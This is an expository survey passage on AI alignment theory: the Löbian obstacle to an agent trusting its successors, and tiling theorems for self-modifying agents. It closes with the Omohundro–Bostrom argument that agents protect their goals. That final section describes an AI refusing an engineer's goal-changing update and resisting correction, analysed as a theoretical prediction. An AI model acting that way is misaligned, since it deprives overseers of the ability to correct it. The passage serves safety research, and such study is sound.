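Weaver called the two constructions clever but thought both had a "nonstandard flavor" that was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. Both constructions change the agent's theory but not the goal.

### Weaver's licence to act

Weaver's own proposal changes what counts as a licence by adding a predicate, "assertible", to the agent's language. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The agent may infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring A from the fact that A is assertible. Such a rule would imply that every justification is sound, including those that used the rule itself, and this circularity leads to contradiction.

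With this weaker notion, a system can prove, in a single statement, that all its theorems are assertible, which is close to what Löb's theorem forbids. Weaver then adds a "box rule", under which "A is assertible" licenses any act that A licenses. The machine with the valve can now act on its assistant's report, because it can infer "A is assertible" from "A is provable". It can also act on "either A is true or A is provable", since A is assertible in both cases.

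The rule is safe only if the starting axioms are true, not merely consistent. Weaver gives the example of arithmetic with the added axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, but with the new predicate it proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so the box rule would let the agent do anything. The agent cannot rule this out for itself, so confidence that the axioms are true has to come from its designers.

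Weaver acknowledges that delegating to a successor that acts is much harder, because the parent must endorse every judgment the successor might make. His solution requires the first agent to prove that its act makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that..."), and the second agent κ₂ times over, where κ₁ is κ₂ + 1. Each agent can then approve the next. The κ's go down by one forever, which ordinary whole numbers cannot do. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number and admits that the system is nonstandard. He represents the goal by a single symbol with no internal structure, and the construction works whatever that symbol means.

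### Reasoners that use probabilities

Real agents are uncertain about most things, but in the MIRI interview Fallenstein doubted that reasoning with probabilities would remove the obstacle. Löb's theorem is one of several related results about the limits of self-reference. Others include Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich language can't define truth for its own sentences, and Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will run forever. Fallenstein said that similar arguments defeat simple-minded ways of reasoning with probabilities.

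More careful approaches do better. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a system can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities and be very nearly right about them. If it gives φ a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that its probability for φ lies between *a* and *b*.

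The system must assign a probability of exactly one half to the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below one half". If it assigned less, it would be certain that it had done so, and therefore certain that the sentence was true, so it would have to assign probability 1. Assigning more than one half fails in the same way. The system knows this probability to within any margin, but not whether it is just below one half. Allowing this small uncertainty lets the system be certain that it gives "3 × 5 = 12" a probability below 10 per cent. No consistent proof system that meets Löb's conditions can prove the corresponding fact about itself, that it has no proof of "3 × 5 = 12".

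In a 2013 post on a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, Stuart Armstrong worked through the derivation with "has probability at least 1 − *a*" in place of "is provable". He argued that any decent theory of this kind has to violate the probabilistic version. One step that weakens is distribution, which infers B from A and "if A then B". An agent that is 90 per cent sure of each premise may be only 80 per cent sure of B. The derivation uses distribution repeatedly, and each use can lower the guaranteed probability further.

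The 2013 result shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but no computer could calculate it. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that a computer can run in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. It also has a form of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on its later self giving a statement a probability above 70 per cent, its present self gives the statement a probability of at least about 70 per cent. It can therefore defer to conclusions it has not yet reached, as A1 wanted to defer to A0's.

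This trust is also limited because the property is guaranteed only in the long run, not on any particular day. It also covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm, and a successor might have a new design or different goals. An agent could rely on its later self's beliefs about bridges without any assurance that this later self would want the road. The 2025 theorems of Demski and colleagues cover the agent's choices as well as its beliefs.

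### Agents that don't know what they know

Ahrenbach tries to avoid the obstacle through a different condition, positive introspection. He starts from the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents, and shows that they fail for agents that can think about self-referential sentences. In the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this about itself. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every sentence, true or false. In the most common logic of belief, an agent never believes a contradiction, but Löb's theorem implies that it does.

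His two replacements drop positive introspection, the assumption that an agent which believes something also believes that it believes it. They require only that the agent have some reason to think its belief might be knowledge. Without positive introspection, line 5 of the derivation is missing and the rest does not follow. This suits a learned network, which may act on a tendency without representing that it has one.

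However, Ahrenbach's change does not fix a problem in the half of these logics that concerns knowledge. He keeps the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Take the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know it. This proves the sentence, so by the rule the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. The proof does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-referential sentences, so he can't exclude this one. The argument does not affect the half that concerns belief, because beliefs can be false. A parent that merely believes its successor to be reliable may therefore be less exposed to contradiction than one that claims to know it.

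### Reasoners that estimate

People often have good reasons for a best guess about a mathematical claim they cannot prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask what a formal version of such reasoning would look like. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. Their *heuristic estimator* takes a statement and a set of arguments, and always returns a probability, which later arguments can change. It works mainly by treating two things as independent until someone points out a connection.

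Their example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if *x* and *x* + 2 are independent, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². This suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved. The same argument applied to *x* and *x* + 1 also predicts infinitely many pairs, with probability 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

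An agent that used an estimator to judge successors would need a good estimate of how often a successor's conclusions are right, rather than the soundness schema, and it could improve the estimate as arguments came in. But the estimate can be wrong, as the neighbouring primes show. Suppose that two safety checks on a successor each miss a given flaw one time in a thousand. If the checks are independent, both miss it one time in a million. If both are networks with the same training, they may tend to miss the same flaws, and the chance that both miss this one could be close to one in a thousand. The estimator would still report one in a million until someone gave it a reason to doubt that the checks were independent.

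Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as indifference to irrelevant arguments, but they knew of no estimator with all six. They also expect that even a good estimator will sometimes give a worse estimate after taking a valid argument into account. The heuristic escape is still a research programme, and nobody yet knows what kind of trust in a successor it would support.

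### The dispute over informal self-trust

Some critics in 2013 thought the inquiry had the wrong starting point. In a long exchange with Fallenstein in the comments on Muehlhauser's *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013), Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, pointed out that people predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and that computer scientists routinely prove useful facts about programs even though no method can settle such facts for every program. An AI that chooses its own successor can choose one that is easy to analyse. For example, it could group the possible states of the world into finitely many classes, work out which classes can lead to which, and check a proposed new routine against that simplified model.

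Fallenstein replied that such tools follow a program's behaviour in detail, whereas the problem concerns a long chain of AIs, each designing the next. The builders of the first AI can't analyse the millionth, because a far more capable AI will have designed it on principles they don't understand. They have to argue that the millionth is safe because each AI in the chain builds only safe successors. The first AI has to argue in the same way, which is where it meets the Löbian obstacle. Paul Christiano argued more modestly that, whether or not self-prediction is hard in practice, no known formal framework captured the thought that "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

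To pinpoint the disagreement, Fallenstein proposed a thought experiment in which a complete computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes to itself, relying on careful informal reasoning to keep its values. Fallenstein expected the emulation to end up broken or with very different values, unless it realized how much confidence each change required and stopped. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach that confidence for most of the changes. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein said that a risk below one in 100 billion at each step would be enough for a 99 per cent chance of success over billions of rewrites. Steinhardt favoured martingales, statistical processes that can bound the total risk over a very long run even if every step is somewhat random. Fallenstein granted that martingales allow slightly larger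 risks at some steps, but thought most steps would still need more confidence than experiments could provide.

Muehlhauser and Fallenstein also questioned whether people are a good precedent for minds that redesign themselves. Muehlhauser's move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism greatly changed how he weighed evidence, but as far as anyone knows, his brain's basic learning algorithms stayed the same. Fallenstein added that people may become or stop being environmentalists, but they don't come to believe that morality requires every everyday tool to be triangular. A change of cognitive architecture could produce values that alien. If so, the stability of human values over a lifetime is weak evidence about a mind that redesigns itself.

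The two sides disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem and objected only that it is too unreliable for the task. Steinhardt agreed, with some hedges, that he took the human example to suggest that some other form of reasoning, more like ours than like logic, could avoid the theorem and be safe enough. Neither could produce an example that would settle the matter.

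Whether careful informal judgment is safe enough depends largely on the number of rewrites. Over ten major redesigns, a risk of one in a thousand at each gives a total risk of about 1 per cent, and informal judgment might conceivably reach that standard. It could not keep the total risk acceptably low over a billion rewrites. In a related discussion of the 2013 paper, another participant asked why an AI would need to modify itself billions of times when people don't. The strength of Fallenstein's argument depends on the answer.

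The proposed remedy also requires a theorem to prove. Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly, partly because someone has to write a correct specification of what the system should do. Fallenstein expected future AIs to manage this and to prove theorems about all their own parts. For a learned image-processing component, the AI might prove only that the component finishes within a certain number of steps, or that it works under assumptions that experience supports. Fallenstein thought experience could be enough there, because the AI can recover from an image-processing mistake, but probably not for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals. A network with distributed values has no separate code of that kind, so it is unclear where the stricter standard would apply.

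### What a network avoids and what it lacks

A network that builds a successor from its trained tendencies does not meet the Löbian obstacle, because it doesn't require a proof before approving the successor. Its judgments also need not satisfy the conditions used to derive the obstacle. For example, it may accept A and "if A then B" but still reject B. Löb's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, so it doesn't prevent a machine from approving a successor without proof. The network would still avoid the obstacle if it stored a utility function, as long as it didn't require proofs.

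The theorem doesn't necessarily apply to such a network just because it uses proofs. A language model can write a formal proof, run a program that checks it, and treat the result as one consideration among many. The theorem becomes relevant if an operator blocks every act until the checker accepts a proof that the act is safe. The network and the checker then form an agent with a criterion of action, and that agent can't approve a successor with the same rule and axioms merely because the successor acts on proofs.

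The network's approval of a successor lacks the support that the criterion was meant to provide. A proof-using parent's approval is correct if the axioms are true, however unfamiliar the situation. A theorem supports a logical inductor's trust in its later self, although only in the long run. The network's approval has neither kind of support. The network may output a statement that it trusts a successor because the two had the same training, but the tendencies that produce this statement might produce it just as readily about a successor with quite different values. The network's judgment may be very good, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the judgment, from tests or a record of earlier successors, and it covers only situations similar enough to the ones it came from.

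## Tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility

An agent that acts only on proofs can still have a stored utility function. The Gödel machine, which Hibbard contrasted with the 2013 agents, is an example.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the machine's proof searcher axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software (including the searcher itself), what the machine may assume about the environment, and the utility function *u*. A replacement program runs only when the searcher finds a proof that ends in a statement of this form:

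*u*(switch to the replacement now) > *u*(keep the present code)

The proof doesn't have to establish either number. For example, if a change doubles the speed of a subroutine that the machine will use for as long as it runs, the machine may be able to prove that the change is worth the time it takes without calculating how much utility it will get in total.

Schmidhuber argues that any rewrite that passes this test is globally optimal. Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better replacement the search might find later. The inequality can therefore be false for a small speed-up that would prevent a large one later. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a guarantee about the real environment also requires them to be true, as Weaver's consistent but false arithmetic illustrates.

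The replacement may overwrite all the machine's software, including the axioms that specify *u*, but the machine uses its current *u* to evaluate every replacement. A machine that earns utility for laying road would adopt a utility function about bridges only if it had proved that this would lead to more road. The machine protects its goal because it stores the goal and can reason about it.

The theorem covers rewrites the machine has proved useful, but doesn't guarantee that it will find any. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful. These may include many of the most important ones. If a rewrite is valuable mainly because the new program will make further rewrites that it has proved useful, the machine has to trust those proofs in advance. It then faces the Löbian obstacle, as A1 does.

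### Why expected utility cannot simply replace G

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's coin bet, the checker approved a bet with an expected payoff of $30, although the suggester had already seen the coin land tails. (The 2013 paper prints $25, a slip that doesn't affect the point.) Now suppose that the suggester always sees the coin first and proposes the bet only on tails, and that doing nothing pays $20. The agent could follow any of four rules:

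| Rule | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | $50 | $10 | $30 |
| Never bet | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Bet only on heads | $50 | $20 | $35 |
| Bet only on tails | $20 | $10 | $15 |

The checker's calculation is correct every time, given what it knows, yet the agent as a whole follows the worst rule in the table. This happens because the checker ignores the evidence that the proposal itself gives about the coin. That evidence could not undermine a valid proof of G, but it changes the expected payoff. A parent therefore can't conclude that its successor's acts will be worth at least $20 on average just because the successor's checker approves only acts that it values at $20 or more.

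A theory can score the whole rule mapping the agent's observations to its actions, as the table does, instead of requiring the successor to observe everything first, as the 2013 paper does.

### Policies and self-modifying acts

The formalism of Demski and colleagues is about policies, which are rules that assign an act to each observation. An observation includes anything the agent remembers. The agent has a prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, and a utility *u*, a quantity that depends on how things turn out.

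A self-modifying act forces the policy's responses to certain other observations. Every self-modifying act *m* has a look-alike *m̂* that appears the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. A policy's *effective policy* is the result of replacing every self-modifying act with its look-alike and writing the forced responses directly into the policy. It produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

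The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the act it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

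An agent that sees heads, updates its beliefs and then maximizes expected utility will refuse to pay, because paying can now only lose it $10. Before the flip, the same agent would have modified itself to pay if it could, so its way of deciding does not tile. A UDT agent pays even after seeing heads, so it doesn't need to modify itself.

### Choosing a whole policy or one act at a time

Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the entire policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. By Theorem 1, such an agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. The theorem's one assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An environment would be unfair in this sense if it punished agents for being written in C++ or rewarded them for rewriting themselves. Any self-modifying policy has an effective policy that contains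 no self-modification and, by Policy Fairness, has the same expected utility. The self-modifying policy therefore can't be better than every policy without self-modification.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one huge calculation, so it never has to trust one of its decisions when making another. A realistic agent must do new thinking when it meets a new situation, and the Vingean principle requires a tiling result to allow for that.

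Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses its response to each observation separately, maximizing expected utility while uncertain about its other responses. This can make it miss the best outcome. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press will be red with probability *q*, then pressing red has an expected value of 5*q* dollars and pressing green 10(1 − *q*) dollars, so it presses red whenever *q* is above two-thirds. With such beliefs, the agent would strictly prefer to press green and modify itself to press green the second time.

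Theorem 2 shows that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying act if such traps are absent. Besides Policy Fairness, it assumes Policy Coordination, the condition that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's own act. The effective version of the agent's own policy is at least as good overall, so each of its acts is at least as good as the one the agent would choose, and none is self-modifying. But the paper calls Policy Coordination "bold and unjustifiable" because it more or less assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what a theory of self-trust should explain.

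### The assumptions of Theorem 3

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 by having the agent reason about how it decides. Suppose the agent faces an observation *o*, where it could take a self-modifying act *m* that forces it to do *b* at another observation *o′*. Let V(*a*) be the expected utility of responding to *o* with *a*, and let V′(*b*) be the expected utility of responding to *o′* with *b*. W(*a*, *b*) is the expected utility of both responses together. The best pair is the *a* and *b* that make W largest, where *a* ranges over acts that are not self-modifying, and B is the description "the later act in the best pair". "Argmax" means the option with the highest score. The theorem has five assumptions:

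- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying act *m* forces exactly one response, *b* at *o′*, where *o′* ≠ *o* and *b* is not self-modifying. A rewrite cannot set off further rewrites.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: V(*m*) = W(*m̂*, *b*). Modifying itself to do *b* is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to and then doing *b* anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: max over *a* of E(*u* given *a* at *o* and B at *o′*) ≥ max over *a* and *b* of W(*a*, *b*). If the agent knows its later act only as "the one in the best pair", it expects at least as much utility as it would from the best pair itself.
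- Action Coordination: P(argmax over *b* of V′(*b*) = B) = 1. The agent is certain that the act that looks best when it considers *o′* alone is also the later act in the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: at every observation *o*, P(the agent's act = argmax over *a* of V(*a*)) = 1. The agent is certain that whatever it does will be the act with the highest expected utility, though it needn't know which act that is.

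Action Coordination can hold even when knowing one response would change the best response elsewhere. In the button problem, an agent that knew its other press was red should press red. The agent still satisfies Action Coordination if *q* is below two-thirds, because green is then the best choice on its own and also belongs to the best pair. An earlier version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, requires that such knowledge never change the best response, so it doesn't cover the button problem.

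The proof compares *m* with the best act that is not self-modifying:

1. V(*m*) = W(*m̂*, *b*), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. W(*m̂*, *b*) is at most the value of the best pair, because *m̂* is not self-modifying.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect at least the value of the best pair if it picks a suitable *a* now and knows only that its later act will be B.
4. By Action Coordination, B is the act that looks best at *o′* alone.
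5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will take that act, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the largest V(*a*) among acts that are not self-modifying.

V(*m*) is therefore no larger than that value. The agent has reached this conclusion without predicting its later act.

### What the theorem implies about goals

The conclusion is only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It may be indifferent, and then it might modify itself anyway. Schmidhuber's alternative version of the Gödel machine rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the new code is at least as good as the present code. An agent that met every assumption of Theorem 3 and broke ties in the same way could replace its future decisions with fixed responses one by one.

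In this formalism, an agent can modify its policy but not its utility function. An agent that wants a road might consider making its later self want a bridge instead. The formalism can represent this change only as a policy of building a bridge in response to later observations, and the present agent would score those actions by how much road they produced. Theorem 3 also wouldn't cover a complete change of goal, because such a change would alter many responses at once.

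Knowledge of Decision Procedure also makes the agent certain that its other decisions will maximize the same *u*, starting from the same prior. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent's goal will stay the same unless the agent itself changes it, which is not guaranteed for a network that its developers are still training.

Theorem 1 only requires the agent to choose by *u*. With this premise, Theorem 3 also requires the agent to represent the fact that it maximizes expected *u*, and to be certain of it. The agent no longer needs proofs, but it must still be able to reason about its goal. An observer who fits an as-if utility function to an agent's choices doesn't give the agent this knowledge.

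Fine-Grained Fairness excludes speed, one of the most common reasons to rewrite a program. A fixed response takes less time than a fresh calculation, so V(*m*) may be larger than W(*m̂*, *b*) if time has value. The Gödel machine's utility function accounts for the resources computation uses, and speed-ups are among the main improvements it searches for. An agent could satisfy every other assumption of Theorem 3 and still prefer to rewrite itself because the new code would run faster.

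### An agent that expects to make mistakes

The theorem's conclusion depends on the agent being certain that it will choose well, as a small example that isn't in the paper shows. Suppose the agent will later choose between two acts worth 10 and 6, and can lock in the better one now. If it is sure that it will choose the better act later, leaving the choice open is also worth 10, so locking gains nothing. If it instead expects to choose wrongly 20 per cent of the time, which violates Knowledge of Decision Procedure, leaving the choice open is worth only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. The agent then strictly prefers to lock in the better act, contrary to the theorem's conclusion.

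Locking can also be a mistake if the agent doesn't yet know which act is better. Suppose its current best guess is wrong with probability *r*, and its better-informed later self will be wrong with probability *e*. Locking is then worth 10 − 4*r* and leaving the choice open is worth 10 − 4*e*, so the agent prefers to lock only if *e* is greater than *r*. If each act is equally likely to be the better one, the agent should leave the choice open unless its later self will do worse than a coin toss. Theorem 3 doesn't cover this kind of lock, because Limited Self-Modification allows an act to fix the response to only one observation. The agent can lock in "if the bridge is out, take the ferry" but not "take the ferry whatever happens".

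A learned policy is likely to be an unreliable maximizer. Suppose a trained game-playing network chooses the best move four times out of five. If it could score outcomes and foresee its own errors, it would have a reason to override its later choices or replace the mechanism that makes them. In the comments on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), one reader proposed studying such cases by taking a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly with an explicit utility function, then slightly damaging its code without changing the objective. The reader predicted that the damaged program would try to restore itself to the original if it were a general enough optimizer and could modify itself.

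The damaged program has reason to change how it decides but keep what it values. The two are easy to tell apart when the utility function is a separate component, but a network with distributed values may have no such component. If a game-playing network runs right when the prize is on the left, it may be pursuing the prize badly, or going right may be one of the things it values. Under either description, a choice is an error only if the options already have scores, such as the 10 and 6, and Theorem 3 assumes that *u* supplies them.

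### The authors' caveats

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and say that the restrictions on self-modification are "obviously severe". They expect that later work can relax Limited Self-Modification considerably, but not remove all limits for an agent that learns from experience. Such an agent can't find out how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it hasn't yet seen all the consequences.

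Faith in Joint Argmax troubles them more. It requires the agent to know or overestimate the value of its later choice without knowing what the choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move you'll make. They say it almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimate has to be as good as if it had already foreseen the choice.

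The assumptions also nest expectations inside other expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities. The 2013 framework for probabilistic logic can handle this but is uncomputable. Logical induction creates a different problem for UDT, because a UDT agent acts on its prior, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything since it has done little computation by then.

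The aim is for the agent to act as if it had learned from later thinking whenever this is to its advantage. A variant of counterfactual mugging illustrates this: the coin may be biased, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should estimate the bias and pay as long as the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice flips and pay, as it would with a fair coin. A UDT agent can thus learn from evidence or disregard it, depending on which serves its prior goals.

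Nobody has shown how to make a UDT agent treat its own calculations this way. It isn't even clear what would count as an observation, since the agent's whole state of belief changes. A sentence listing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities would be far longer than any sentence it currently assigns a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this length problem. The paper conjectures that this and a few further conditions would be enough for a more realistic tiling theorem, but does not prove one.

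### An attempt to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax

*Tiling Without Omniscience: Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript on a personal website, tries to replace the exact assumption with one that a learning agent could satisfy. It has no named author, date or sign of peer review, though it must be later than the September 2025 manuscript it cites. Its claims are best treated as unverified.

Its first result is that if Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, then the agent values a self-modifying act at most ε more than its best alternative. The error enters the proof at one step, and later steps do not magnify it. The manuscript then allows for errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, which also add up. Small errors permit a small preference for self-modification, much as the later self's mistakes in the 10-and-6 example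 made locking worth 0.8.

The manuscript makes the errors shrink by using an agent that faces its decision repeatedly and tests hypotheses, each of which recommends acts and promises a reward. Under its conditions, the average error over all rounds approaches zero. But the average can approach zero while errors continue forever. An agent might err in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which make up an ever smaller share of the total. If it could rewrite itself irreversibly, a strict preference for doing so in one of those rounds might be enough to cause the rewrite.

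The main version also requires a kind of independence between the agent's responses to different observations. The manuscript offers two ways to avoid this requirement. In one, the agent settles for the best result within a restricted class of situations, which may not be the best overall. In the other, the agent commits to trying every combination of acts infinitely often, at an ever lower rate. This would make learning more reliable, but a road-builder that did it would have to keep trying combinations that bring down the bridge. The manuscript still assumes Limited Self-Modification and leaves open the case of a successor that forms its beliefs separately, as a newly built agent would.

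### What the research is for

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski invited people to work on tiling with him through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. His *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) says that he had drafted the paper in 2024 and that Hsia and Rapoport became coauthors through this project.

He gives four reasons to look for tiling theorems. The theorems could show when AI systems will preserve their own safety properties, and when people can justifiably trust an AI. They could also help explain when an AI will leave people free to correct it. Finally, they could test theories of rational choice, since a theory that recommends abandoning itself is in some sense inconsistent. He thinks tiling theory needs much more work before it yields advice that isn't obvious.

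In a comment below the post, Demski writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He considers expected-value maximization a better way to look at agents, and would rather prove that the safety properties of a whole system tile than require a proof for every action. Another commenter suggests studying learning systems whose basic learning method stays fixed, which describes much of current deep learning. Demski replies that without understanding the algorithm that training produces, nobody can rule out inner agents with their own views about self-improvement.

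Demski expects the research on computational uncertainty to apply mainly to AIs whose values are "entirely pinned down in a strong sense", but he hopes to go beyond such cases. A logical inductor forms its beliefs through a market of simple traders, each betting on some pattern. One of his ideas is to give the traders values as well as beliefs, which he notes resembles shard theory. Such an agent could have many competing values and no single *u*, but he had not yet produced a tiling theorem for it.

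His more recent plans also move away from UDT. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training programme MATS, he now wants to study trust between agents that do update on evidence. One logical inductor would represent human scientific and philosophical progress, another would represent AI progress, and he wants to find out when one should trust the other. According to another MATS profile, he hopes the theory will eventually produce advice for engineers who work on large language models. He is also trying to guess this advice so that researchers can test the ideas sooner, but he describes this work as more speculative.

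## The argument that agents will protect their goals

The 2025 theorems let an agent modify its policy but not its utility function, so they don't show whether an agent would want to change its goal if it could. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that it usually would not, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. In a talk, Omohundro describes a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist agent. By the agent's original standards, this is worse than being switched off, because it would now burn books.

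### The premises

Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent has a final goal about the future.
2. It foresees that a certain change would alter what its later self pursues.
3. It judges the resulting future by its present goal.
4. Its later self's efforts affect how far the world meets that goal.
5. It can act on its judgment, for example by refusing the change.

If all five hold, the agent will try to prevent the change, unless the change also brings a gain that outweighs the loss, as judged by the agent's present goal.

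Suppose a machine is building a road to the coast, and on Monday an engineer offers it an update that would make it want to build bridges instead from Tuesday on. A goal such as "there is a road to the coast by the end of the year" is enough to give the machine a reason to refuse, even if it has no stored utility function. But if the machine only tries to improve its next sensor reading, nothing that happens on Tuesday matters to it on Monday, including what it will want then.

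The machine needs to know how it works to foresee the effect of the update, but its goal can take any form. It might read its own code and find the part that the update would replace. It might also have seen twenty similar machines take the update and start building bridges, which would be enough even if it could not identify a goal inside any machine, including itself.

The most demanding premise is that the agent judges the future by its present goal. When the machine forecasts a future in which it builds bridges, it must judge that future by whether the road exists. A stored utility function or a goal sentence makes this possible. Distributed values might too, if the tendencies that make them up respond to forecasts as well as to the current situation.

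An as-if utility function doesn't establish that the machine makes this judgment. An observer might fit a function to everything the machine has done on the building site and conclude that it wants road, but none of those choices was about its own goals. If the observer also knows how the machine responds to updates, and the same function fits those responses, the function does describe a machine that protects its goal, but it doesn't explain why the machine does so.

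The last two premises depend on the machine's situation, not on how it holds its goal. If another crew will finish the road anyway, the machine loses little by changing its goal. If the engineer can install the update without the machine's consent, the machine may object but be unable to stop it.

The argument requires something in the agent that can evaluate a forecast of how the agent would behave after being changed. A stored utility function is the simplest way to do this, but the argument doesn't require one.

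### When an agent would change its own goal

Omohundro lists three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is a physical thing. The first is an agent whose utility is the total time for which its stored function has the value zero. Such an agent does best by replacing the function, but he considers this case too obscure for anyone to build. The second is an agent that deletes parts of a large function that it never expects to use, in order to free storage. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, comes from game theory. An agent in a conflict can make its threats credible by changing its utility function to favor retaliation even at a loss to itself, then showing the new function to its opponent.

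Bostrom lists four exceptions. Social signalling covers promises as well as threats. An agent that nobody trusts might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments and let potential partners verify that it has done so. Other agents may care what it wants, which gives it a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate them. An agent may also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. The fourth exception is storage costs.

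Two of Bostrom's footnotes add further cases. An agent that revises its picture of what the world is made of may have to restate its goal in the new terms. An agent that treats its decisions as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will decide might adopt an altruistic goal towards them, because doing so would suggest that they will do the same. Bostrom notes that this second agent could get an equivalent result by acting at each moment as if it had that goal.

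In all these cases, the agent changes its goal because it judges that the change serves its present goal. The exceptions therefore limit the conclusion that agents will protect their goals, without weakening the premise that agents judge changes by their present goals. Some of the exceptions depend more on the form of the goal than the main argument does. An agent can delete an unused part of its utility function only if the function has parts it can find. It can prove to a partner that it now values keeping promises only if the partner can inspect its values or has other good evidence of them. A network with distributed values could meet the premises of the main argument and still be unable to use these exceptions.

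### Omohundro's claim that goals will become explicit

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro also claims that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He argues that such a system will foresee that its later versions will modify themselves too, and will want those modifications to serve its present goals. A list of goals is not enough when the goals conflict. A robot that wants to play both chess and checkers has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, and a utility function specifies that trade-off.

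If Omohundro is right, agents acquire stored utility functions, so the argument for goal protection doesn't have to assume them. But a system has this reason to write down its goals only if it already judges its later versions by its present goals. It also has to find out what those goals are. Suppose training gave the road machine tendencies to lengthen the road and to steer round houses, and the two have never seriously conflicted. These tendencies may not determine how many metres of road are worth one house. To write a utility function, the machine has to pick a number, and its later versions will act on that number in cases where the original might have acted differently.

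Making the goal explicit would then also change it. Omohundro warns that a modification that subtly changes a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its current standards, for its entire future. To avoid this, a system might postpone writing down its goals until it understood them better, which could take a long time.

Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove all its irrationalities if this doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom is more doubtful that an agent would fix incoherent beliefs, which is a related case. An agent that expects no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent, and it saves effort. He is discussing probabilities, but an agent could similarly leave two goals unreconciled until the conflict harmed it.

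### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an ordinary act and its utility function for the next step. (In another version, it chooses its next policy instead of its next utility function.) It can make any change at any time. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by γ, a number below 1, for each step into the future, so later utility counts for less.

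Such an agent can value its future in three ways. Let *t* be the present step, *k* a present or future step, and *h*ₖ everything that has happened by the end of step *k*.

- A *hedonistic* agent maximizes the expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ). It scores each step with the utility function that it will have by then.
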